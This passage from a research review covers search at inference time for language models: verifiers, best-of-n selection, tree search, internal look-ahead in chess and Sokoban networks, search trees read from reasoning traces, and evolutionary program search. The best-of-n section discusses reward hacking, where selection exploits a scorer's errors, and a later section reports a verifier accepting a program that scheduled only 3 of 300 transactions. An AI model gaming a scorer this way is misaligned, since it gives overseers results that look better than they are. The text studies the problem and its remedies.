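The reward model's failure to pick correct answers is harder to justify. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school-level problems and found over 90% of it sound, including most of the reasoning on problems that the answering model rarely solved. A better verifier could have used that reasoning to identify correct answers.

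Asking several language models to judge each answer helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose each judge independently accepts 90% of right answers, and one wrong answer in ten is persuasive enough that each judge has an 80% chance of accepting it. A majority of three judges then accepts 1.08 times as many right answers as a single judge, but 1.12 times as many wrong ones. With real judges, majority voting increased false acceptances by the larger factor on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

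So the best way to split a budget between generating answers and checking them varies. Iyengar fitted the formula to small samples of labelled answers to choose the split. The results were within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

Checking only the final answer can also make results look better than they are. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic marking gave higher scores than manual marking, whatever the number of samples, and that harder benchmarks had more false positives.

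### Judging unfinished plans

Tree search relies on its scorer much more heavily than re-ranking does, because the scores determine which partial plans it continues. If a plan involves five choices, a scorer that gets each one right 80% of the time gets all five right only 33% of the time. At 90% per choice the figure is 59%, and at 98% it is 90%.

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* tested how tree search depends on the scorer's accuracy by controlling that accuracy directly. Chen and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. They simulated a scorer by taking the correct score for each program and inverting it at a chosen rate. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking and repeated correction. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it began to overtake them. With a perfect scorer, tree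 search solved 76.2% of the tasks in Spider, a set of database questions, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking.

On Spider, tree search did not beat re-ranking even with a real judge that was 90% accurate. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the right query in 67% of pairs, and in 90% when it was also told whether each query ran and what it returned. Tree search with this improved judge solved 66.0% of the tasks, while re-ranking solved 67.0%. Chen and colleagues found that in at least half of the cases where re-ranking with their strongest judges succeeded and tree search failed, the judge had scored a wrong program above a right one. In the rest, the search had stopped before finding a right one.

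Newer models are better judges, but it's unclear whether that makes tree search worth using. GPT-4-Turbo picked the right program in 94% of pairs on the mathematics problems but only 76% on the database questions. Chen and colleagues left it out of the full comparison because of its cost. Current models would probably do better on both kinds of problem. They also do some checking within a single answer, as o3 did when it compared a fast program with a slow one, so an outside search has less to add. But a better generator's mistakes are more plausible, which makes them harder to judge. The 90% threshold comes from one weak generator on fairly short tasks, so it's a poor guide to the accuracy a current system would need.

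### When the top score goes to a mistake

In *best-of-n*, a system draws n candidates, uses a scorer to give each one a number, and submits the one with the highest score. The scorer tends to overrate the winner, and this tendency grows with n.

Suppose that candidate quality and the scorer's errors both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The top-scoring candidate is then about 1.1 standard deviations better than average when chosen from 10 candidates, and about 2.3 when chosen from 1,000. A perfect verifier would reach 1.5 and 3.2, so more candidates still help an imperfect scorer, but by less. The scorer also overrates its winners by 1.1 and 2.3 standard deviations, so half of their score above the average is error.

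Adding candidates makes results worse only if wrong answers dominate the very highest scores. Suppose 30% of answers are right and the scorer rates them above nearly all wrong ones, but one answer in 500 is wrong and gets the top score. Best-of-n is right 95% of the time with 10 candidates, 82% with 100 and 14% with 1,000. This decline is called *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured such a fall in accuracy with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a publicly available reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%.

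Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how bad this can get. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the best possible reward by at most about

C/N + ε√N

where N is the number of candidates. C measures how rarely the policy produces good answers. If there is a single right answer with probability p, C is 1/p. The scorer's typical error, ε, is the square root of its mean squared error on answers drawn from the policy.

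The first term shrinks as N grows, because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because the scorer can be badly wrong about rare answers and still have a low average error. An answer with probability 1/N adds only 1/N of its squared error to the average, so its error can be as large as ε√N without pushing the average above ε². Drawing N candidates gives a good chance of including such an answer.

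With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 0.20 at 100 candidates, 0.33 at 1,000 and 1.0 at 10,000. It is lowest at about 160 candidates. Halving the scorer's error lowers the minimum sum by 37%, while doubling the probability of a right answer lowers it by 21%. These are worst-case figures, and real scorers may do better. But Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n does get worse at this rate on some problems.

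### Distrusting unusual answers

Huang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a method that favours answers with higher scores but limits how much it can raise any answer's probability. If the limit is a factor of 20, the method will return an overrated answer that the policy gives once in 10,000 attempts at most once in 500, however many candidates the system draws. They proved that with this limit, performance never falls below a fixed level as N grows. In their GSM8K experiments, the method's accuracy held steady where that of best-of-n declined.

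Di and colleagues combined voting with scoring. Their method discards any answer whose share of the samples falls below a threshold, then submits the highest-scoring answer that remains. With 500 samples from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, best-of-n scored 83.6%, majority voting 86.4%, and the combination between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. On AIME 2024, best-of-n tended to get worse as the number of samples rose to 2,000, while the combination stayed fairly steady.

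Yu and colleagues considered Huang and colleagues' method too conservative, because it penalises unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K problems. They subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the network predicts poorly, because the answer is then probably unlike those the reward model can judge. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates.

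| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On two of the three benchmarks, choosing the most ordinary answer worked better than using the reward model at all. This is good evidence that the penalty helps with a weak scorer, but little evidence of what it would add to a strong one.

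All three remedies give up some of the benefit of a wide search. The 0.5% threshold that Di and colleagues used in most of their AIME tests will almost always discard an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts, even if that answer is right and the scorer rates it highest. Yet taking many samples matters most on problems where the right answer is this rare. An unreliable scorer therefore limits how varied the useful candidates can be, as well as how many there can be.

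### More search, fewer right answers

More search can also make the results of a tree search worse. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, fixed one such failure without changing the model or its scorer. They trained Llama2-7B on GSM8K and on Game24, a game of combining four numbers to make 24. A value network estimated how likely each partial solution was to lead to a right answer. They compared AlphaZero's rule for choosing which branch to follow with a replacement called ReSCALE.

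| Search budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero rule | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero rule | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

In the failures, Ugadiarov and colleagues found that the AlphaZero rule had concentrated on a few possible steps and neglected the rest. Larger budgets made this worse, because the search favoured the step it had visited most. ReSCALE instead uses *sequential halving* to choose each step. With eight possible steps and 24 simulations, it tries each step once, keeps the best four and tries each twice more, then keeps the best two and tries each four more times. It also adds random noise when choosing which steps to consider. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing the halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

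The model and value network stayed the same, so the gain came from dividing the budget differently, but it was modest. ReSCALE improved by only half a point on GSM8K between the medium and large budgets, so it mostly kept accuracy from falling. The AlphaZero rule's decline on Game24 is only 1.4 points, not much more than the typical variation of about 1 point between settings. The larger budgets allowed more options per step and deeper trees as well as more simulations, so the table doesn't show the effect of simulations alone. The result may not carry over to other tasks, since Alsakka's similar scheme made his chess program considerably weaker at the same number of simulations.

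### Whether a better verifier is better guidance

A better verifier improves guidance only if its scores affect which candidates the search explores. In re-ranking they don't, because the candidates already exist. When Chen and colleagues gave a fine-tuned verifier the results of running each query, re-ranking on Spider improved from 61.5% to 70.3% with the same generator and number of candidates, so the gain came from selection alone. The same change raised the tree search score from 56.0% to 67.5%, but that gain combines selection with guidance because the verifier's scores also determined which partial queries were extended. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's rewards change the policy, so a better verifier can improve the guidance of every later search.

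To separate a new verifier's effect on selection from its effect on guidance in a tree search, researchers could first run the old and new verifiers on the same saved pool of candidates. The difference in accuracy would measure the gain from better selection. They could then let each verifier guide its own search, but use the new verifier to make the final choice in both searches. Any remaining difference would come from guidance.

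## Search inside a network and inside a chain of thought

Computing a heuristic can involve planning. Each time FF scores a state, it finds a complete plan for a simplified version of the task, but the planner's count of expansions doesn't include that work. A neural network might do something similar within a single evaluation, which would help explain how DeepMind's chess network plays so well without an external search. If so, part of what researchers measure as better guidance is search that their budgets don't include.

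Any search a chess network does is hidden in its internal activity. A reasoning model writes out some of its search as text, which is easier to read, but the model may not use what it has written.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with the engine's tree search switched off. The network alone is rated above 2,600 on Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them at every layer, so researchers can examine what it has stored about a given square at a given layer.

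"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela Chess Zero's network on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't, because those probably require calculation. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Choosing the knight move makes sense only if some part of the network has taken the rook move into account.

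To test for this, Jenner and colleagues made a second version of each position with one small change, such as a missing piece, that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. As Leela processed the original position, they replaced the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the changed position, then let the calculation continue. At layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square where the player's *following* move would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.

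They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the landing square of the later move to the landing square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect at least as large as a cut from 50% to 18%. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers. It predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. The network therefore contains information about the later move, and the alterations show that it uses this information.

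These tests followed only the best line of play, so they don't show whether the network compares several lines. The puzzles were also unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent replied by moving to the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. A probe could still predict the seventh-ply move, but only slightly, and that depth seems to be near the network's limit. How much a later move mattered depended heavily on the type of position. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disturbing the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other. The network therefore seems to hold more than one candidate plan, though probably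 very few compared with the thousands of positions in an external search.

An external search that visits the same positions partly repeats this work. That may be one reason more training could replace so much search in Jones's Hex experiments, though nobody has checked those networks for look-ahead.

### A right move that the network drops

Internal look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if its later layers added nothing. Its rating on their scale was about 1,080 after 11 of the 15 layers, 1,670 after 14, and 2,268 after all 15. In many puzzles, though, an intermediate layer had the right move and the final layer had a wrong one. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network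 solved.

Counting a puzzle as found when any layer gets it right is a little like measuring pass@k, and some layers will be right by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The effects followed the same pattern as in solved puzzles but were somewhat smaller, so luck probably explains only some of the cases.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Its late layers gave more weight to safety. Pushing the network's internal activity away from that preference led it to the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same push would probably cause mistakes in some ordinary positions, where the safe move is best.

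A very small external search would often have corrected the mistake. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value function rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose, so a one-ply search comparing those two moves would have favoured the right one. Even when a policy does some search internally, an external search can still help by applying the network's value function to the positions that follow candidate moves.

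### Changing a plan in Sokoban

A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation on every position. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it can keep working on a plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports tests of such a network, including probes for the directions in which the player and the boxes would move.

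Most of the probes predicted well. The researchers then used each one to change the network's internal state to represent a different direction, and checked whether the player's moves changed to match. Most probes had little effect on play, the probe for the player's direction had a mild effect, and only the probe for the boxes' directions had a strong one. A probe can evidently read information that plays little part in the network's decisions.

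When two plans were equally good, the researchers could hold the network to one of them by intervening repeatedly. If they imposed a worse plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. A network replaying a fixed sequence of stored moves would not recover like this. The test doesn't show how many alternatives the network considered while replanning, so it can't distinguish a wide internal search from good judgement about what to do next.

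### Search trees in written reasoning

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play 4-in-a-row against one another, with four games per pair. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with complete traces, which produced 9,696 traces over 1,092 games.

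GPT-5 read each trace and arranged the moves it considered into a tree. Suppose a trace considers playing at A or D, and considers the opponent replying to A at B or C. The tree's breadth is 2, because it has two first moves, and its depth is 2, because its longest line has two plies, A and a reply. On 140 traces that a person also transcribed, GPT-5 got the depth exactly right in 98.6% and the breadth in 87.9%. In those traces, the person counted 800 first moves, 186 replies and 164 later moves, so most of the search was very shallow. Average depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, depending on the model.

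Models with larger trees won more often. Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each model's win rate from the average breadth and depth of its trees. Greater breadth predicted a higher win rate (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025), but depth had no detectable association with win rate after controlling for breadth (coefficient −0.015, p = 0.82).

That is weak evidence that depth doesn't matter. With 14 data points, a p-value of 0.82 implies a 95% confidence interval for the depth coefficient of roughly −0.16 to +0.13, which includes the coefficient for breadth. The points also aren't independent, because they come from six model families and GPT-OSS-120B appears twice, at medium and high reasoning effort. Broad and deep search tended to go together, which makes their effects harder to separate. A better model may also consider more moves and judge them better, in which case breadth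 would predict winning without causing all of it.

The two GPT-OSS-120B entries make a cleaner comparison because they use the same model. At high effort, the model wrote more, produced larger trees and won more games. Chen and colleagues reasonably take this as causal evidence that more deliberation helps. But extra text can add first moves, deeper lines and further checks of the board at once, so the comparison supports a larger budget but does not show that breadth causes the improvement.

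### Whether the deeper lines affect the move

Chen and colleagues next asked which rule best predicted the language models' moves. All their rules score a board with the same formula, which counts patterns such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. The *myopic* rule scores only the board right after each first move. The *full-tree* rule scores the board at the end of each sequence of moves in the trace and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option.

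The myopic rule predicted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one rule was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. A third rule could give deeper positions any weight between zero and one, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula, the weight was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three. Two of those three were the GPT-OSS-120B entries, so this model, which gained from extra effort, may be one of the few that make some use of deeper positions.

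The full-tree rule may also do badly because it compares boards at different depths. In the example above, it scores A by the worse of two boards on which the opponent has just replied, but scores D by a board with no reply. An opponent's good reply usually makes a board look worse, so the rule gives lower scores to the moves explored most deeply in a trace. If those are also the moves the models are likely to play, the rule will predict their choices poorly even when the deeper lines matter.

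Removing text from the traces avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to label each paragraph in three models' traces by the candidate move it concerned and how far ahead it went. They then deleted some paragraphs and had the model choose a move again from the remaining text, without further reasoning. Deleting only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table gives the share of turns in which larger cuts changed each model's move.

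| Text deleted, besides the final decision | From the chosen move's branch | From the largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All but paragraphs on the first move alone | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but keeping paragraphs on replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, because deleting the chosen branch often changed the move and deleting another branch hardly ever did. Restoring just the paragraphs about the first move brought back nearly all the original choices, and adding the replies made almost no difference.

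Even so, some of the restored paragraphs may contain the results of deeper search. If a model works through three replies and then writes "so A looks strong", that sentence mentions only the first move. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need to reread the deeper lines to make its final choice, but it can't rule out that those lines influenced the model's earlier verdict on A.

In 40% to 68% of turns, the model played the same move even with the whole branch removed, so its description of the board, or the judgement it makes in a single pass, was enough to choose the move. The fitted formula also supports this, because models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more often. An open line of three shows what the opponent could do next turn, so recognising the pattern partly replaces looking ahead.

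### How people play the same game

Human players seem to depend more on depth. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied people playing 4-in-a-row and, according to Chen and colleagues, estimated that players look 4 to 6 plies ahead, and further as they gain expertise. A model with tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic one, the opposite of the result for language models.

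The two sets of figures come from different methods. Nobody can observe a person's search tree directly, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred it by fitting a model to people's moves, whereas Chen and colleagues read it from a language model's written reasoning. A language model may look ahead internally without writing it down, as Leela's network does, so its written reasoning could understate its planning depth. The finding that human experts plan deeper than novices is more reliable than the comparison of people with machines, because it uses a single method. Results from older chess studies are more mixed on whether experts search more than novices.

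People may also have more reason than language models to use the lines they consider. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe brain recordings in which deliberate step-by-step simulation took about 800 milliseconds per state. At that speed, following a line and then ignoring it wastes a lot of a player's time. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models face no comparable pressure to drop deliberation that doesn't affect their decisions.

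Ignoring deep lines could also be sensible for a model that loses track of the board. If it updates the position correctly 90% of the time at each ply, it has the correct position four plies ahead only 66% of the time. Chen and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. If they are right, a model that tracked the board more accurately would gain more from depth, and the advantage of breadth in their tournament might shrink. This remains an open question because they tested only one game and no current frontier model.

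### How many lines to open

The best breadth also depends on how many attempts are available. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of Twenty Questions about research ideas. A model receives the problem a published paper addresses and asks up to 100 yes-or-no questions to work out the paper's solution. A panel of language models scores its guesses from 1 to 10. Gao and colleagues turned 1,200 games played by six models into trees, in which each question either follows up an earlier one or starts a new line of questioning.

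Scores peaked at about 8.3 lines per game, after adjusting for differences between models and between papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 opened only about 5 and tended to ask about one variation of the same idea after another. GPT-OSS-120B opened 13.7 and often left a line right after getting a yes. The three strongest models opened 7.2 to 8.2. This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, because a model whose ideas keep failing has good reason to open more lines. The peak would probably move if the number of questions changed.

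Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, argue that the best balance also depends on how varied a model's answers already are. They compared 16 independent answers to difficult mathematics problems with a method that began from six different openings and spent the rest of the same budget refining them. One version branched at points where the model had been uncertain, and the other had the model criticise a failed answer and try again. Both versions mostly helped or made no difference for models with instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, but they did not improve base models and sometimes made them worse.

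A simple calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose only one approach to a problem works. A model that picks it half the time will almost certainly try it in 16 independent answers, and has a 98% chance of including it among six random openings. Limiting the search to six openings costs this model very little. If a more varied model picks the approach one time in ten, the chance falls from 81% with 16 answers to 47% with six openings, and no amount of refinement helps if the approach is missing. (Choosing openings for their differences, as Choraria and colleagues did, would reduce the loss.)

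Reinforcement learning often narrows the range of answers a model gives, so a developer using such a model may do better to spend more of the search budget refining existing answers and less sampling new ones. This conflicts less with the 4-in-a-row results than it seems to, because both refinement methods worked on answers that had already failed a check, whereas a model imagining its opponent's replies gets no such feedback. Deeper search may therefore help mainly when it brings in new information.

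### Finding a candidate or recognising it

Wider search also requires a model to generate the right candidate. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TsuGO* with Go problems in which a player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. In one condition the model chose from four listed moves, and in the other it had to find the move without a list. The table shows accuracy on the easy problems. The middle column adjusts for guessing by assuming that a system that can't solve a problem picks one of the four moves at random.

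| System | With four moves listed | Adjusted for guessing | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0% | 36% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 73% | 65.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.0% | 8% | 2.4% |
| KataGo (Go engine) | 97.0% | 96% | 49.0% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck for language models is open search, in which they must find a move without a list of options. The raw drop in scores without the list exaggerates this, since guessing accounts for about two-thirds of Kimi-K2.5's loss. On medium problems, Kimi-K2.5 scored 28.4% with the list, which is hardly better than chance, and correcting for guessing takes that below the 11.0% it scored without the list. The wrong options were nearby moves that search programs had suggested, so they may have misled models that would have done better by guessing. KataGo, a strong engine that examined 200 positions per problem, lost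 more than any of the three language models, so the drop can't come only from a weakness in how language models search.

*RE-SEARCH* gives better evidence that weaker models lack candidates, because it varied both which models proposed the questions and how they were chosen. On its own, GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.16 after 30 questions. Choosing each question from four of its own proposals raised this to 4.57, and choosing from proposals by four different models raised it to 5.20. When Gao and colleagues picked at random from the four models' proposals, the score was only 4.43, so better candidates helped only when they were chosen with some judgement.

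Gao and colleagues conclude that models can recognise good ideas and questions that they can't produce. GPT-5.4, their strongest model, is a partial exception. It scored 5.19 when it chose from the shared proposals, 0.59 points less than when it played alone. Its own question was among the four proposals in every round, so a perfect judge could have matched the solo score by always choosing that question.

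## Evolving programs and finding proofs

Unlike repeated sampling, an evolutionary program search gives the model some of its best earlier programs to improve on. Google DeepMind built two well-known systems of this kind, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). Both work only on problems where a computer can score every candidate.

### The loop

One of FunSearch's tasks was to find large *cap sets*. These are sets of points on a grid with three values in each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. A person writes a program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't form a line with two points already in the set. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities, so FunSearch searches for a heuristic that the hand-written program uses.

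In each round, FunSearch puts two earlier functions from a database in a prompt, and the model writes a new version. An evaluator then runs the whole program and scores it by the size of the set it builds. If the function works, FunSearch stores it with its score. The database is divided into separate populations, called islands. From time to time, FunSearch replaces the programs on the weakest islands with good ones from the others. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, a new record. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports that only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

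*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general system that edits whole files of code. Its prompts can include earlier programs with their scores and outputs, and background material from the user. Gemini 2.0 Flash makes many quick proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro makes occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known for 56 years.

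The guidance in this loop comes from the model and from the rule that chooses which earlier programs to show it. The evaluator serves as the verifier, but its scores also affect guidance by influencing that choice. The islands and the mixture of models make the candidate programs more varied. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures are more varied.

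The budget is harder to define because, on many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve's programs are themselves search programs. Each has a fixed time (1,000 seconds, for example) to improve on the best construction so far, and a count of programs leaves out this inner search.

### Removing one part at a time

FunSearch's developers tested its parts on a related problem, building an "admissible set" of 3,003 vectors. They ran each version five times and compared versions by the number of programs generated, up to about 2.5 million. The full system built the complete set in two of its five runs, and in only one when prompts included one earlier program instead of two. It never succeeded with a single island, with the same starting prompt every time, or without the hand-written program around the priority function.

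Two successes against none is weak evidence, because both would come from the full system 22% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The average set size is more informative, and it fell most when the developers removed the hand-written program or the evolving prompts.

They also replaced the language model with random changes to the code. After more than 50 million programs, these runs had stopped improving and were still at least 240 vectors short of the complete set. The full system had needed about two million programs to build that set, so trying 25 times as many programs didn't make up for losing the model's guidance.

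Novikov and colleagues ran similar tests on AlphaEvolve, using matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. One version removed evolution by always giving the model the initial program, and another left out the background material. On matrix multiplication, they also tried replacing the mixture of models with a single small one, evolving only one part of the code, and stopping the system from rewriting its own instructions. They report that every removal made the results significantly worse. They plotted the losses against the share of the computing budget used, averaging three runs per target, but gave no numbers. Using only the small model probably both weakened the guidance and narrowed the range of candidate programs, since they had chosen the mixture partly for its variety.

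FunSearch, by contrast, did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, but the two systems differ in so many ways that the reduction can't be attributed to better models alone.

*DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested what the evolving prompts contribute. The model did about as well when given the best earlier programs without their scores as it did with them. When given randomly chosen earlier programs with their scores, its performance fell sharply. The model evidently learns from good examples and makes little use of the scores.

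Good examples may not be enough if the model lacks the right idea. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), 100 rounds of ordinary evolution raised the score on one problem from 0.791 to only 0.797. Having the system research ideas before writing code, along with better debugging, produced clear improvements. Because these changes were made together, the gain can't be attributed to better ideas alone.

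### Evolution against fresh samples

Evolutionary prompts are long because they contain earlier programs, so a comparison that gives evolution and repeated sampling the same number of programs gives evolution much more computation. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run, using GPT-5-mini. They also drew 8,000 independent programs per task from the same model. An evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent one took 4,000 to 6,000.

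The table shows how far the best evolved program scored above the best independent one, as a range over the three methods.

| Task | Lead at equal numbers of programs | Lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (placing points so that no three form a small triangle) | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data broadcasts | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
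| Scheduling transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling language-model servers | about 0% | about 0% |

Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolution is often an artefact of the accounting, but their figures support a milder claim. Counting tokens lowered evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%, and most of the leads were small under either count. Verifier error mattered far more. On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary method at first scored five times as high as sampling because the verifier accepted a program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Once they excluded such programs, the method's lead was 2%.

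Small percentages can matter on these tasks. AlphaEvolve set a record in a circle-packing problem by raising the sum of the radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358, less than 0.1%. The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out, after evolution had used about a fifth of its recorded programs. By then, doubling the number of samples added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% on any task, while evolution was still improving. A longer search would probably have widened evolution's lead.

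*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run, the evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. Each method made the same number of proposals, but evolution may again have used more tokens.

The size of the lead depends on the model as well as the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Oved and colleagues found that evolution led by an average of 30% on the three planning and scheduling tasks when given the same number of tokens, and by more than 50% on data broadcasts, where it had almost no lead with GPT-5-mini. They don't establish why the results differ between models.

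A developer also has to choose between one long evolutionary run and several short ones that search independently. *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared such splits on the same five tasks. When each method could try about 800 programs for scheduling language-model servers, one did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds and another with 36 runs of 22. On data broadcasts, the method that ranked last on a single run ranked first when each method could keep its best result from 40 runs. Published rankings often rest on one run per method, so they may be a poor guide to which method is better at a larger budget.

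### Training during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve change the model's prompts but not its weights. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) introduced EvoTune, which also trains the model during the search, using reinforcement learning on the scores of its programs. EvoTune's 50 best programs scored higher than those from a FunSearch-style search without training, for every model, task and number of samples tested. The gap usually widened as the search went on, so at equal numbers of programs, the extra guidance helped more in larger searches. However, EvoTune also used additional computation for the training.

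AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, combines search and training to find proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A state in its search is a list of statements that remain to be proved, and an action is a proof step. A neural network supplies the policy and value function for a tree search much like AlphaZero's. One difference is that a step can split a statement into several parts, all of which must be proved. For instance, a proof by induction must show both that the first case holds and that each case implies the next.

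A system can't learn by reinforcement from a problem it never solves, so AlphaProof generates many variants of the target problem, such as special cases and simpler versions. It tries to prove or disprove these variants and trains its network on the proofs it finds. It then returns to the target with a policy and value function adapted to that kind of problem. AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some took it up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

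Training on variants improves guidance through much more search, because the system must also look for proofs of the variants. A fair test would compare it with using the same computing time to search longer on the original problem with an unchanged network. The training is likely to help most when the network assigns almost no probability to a necessary step.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released a set of 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

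GPT-6 Astra, in a version that OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting all attempts, it solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
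| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

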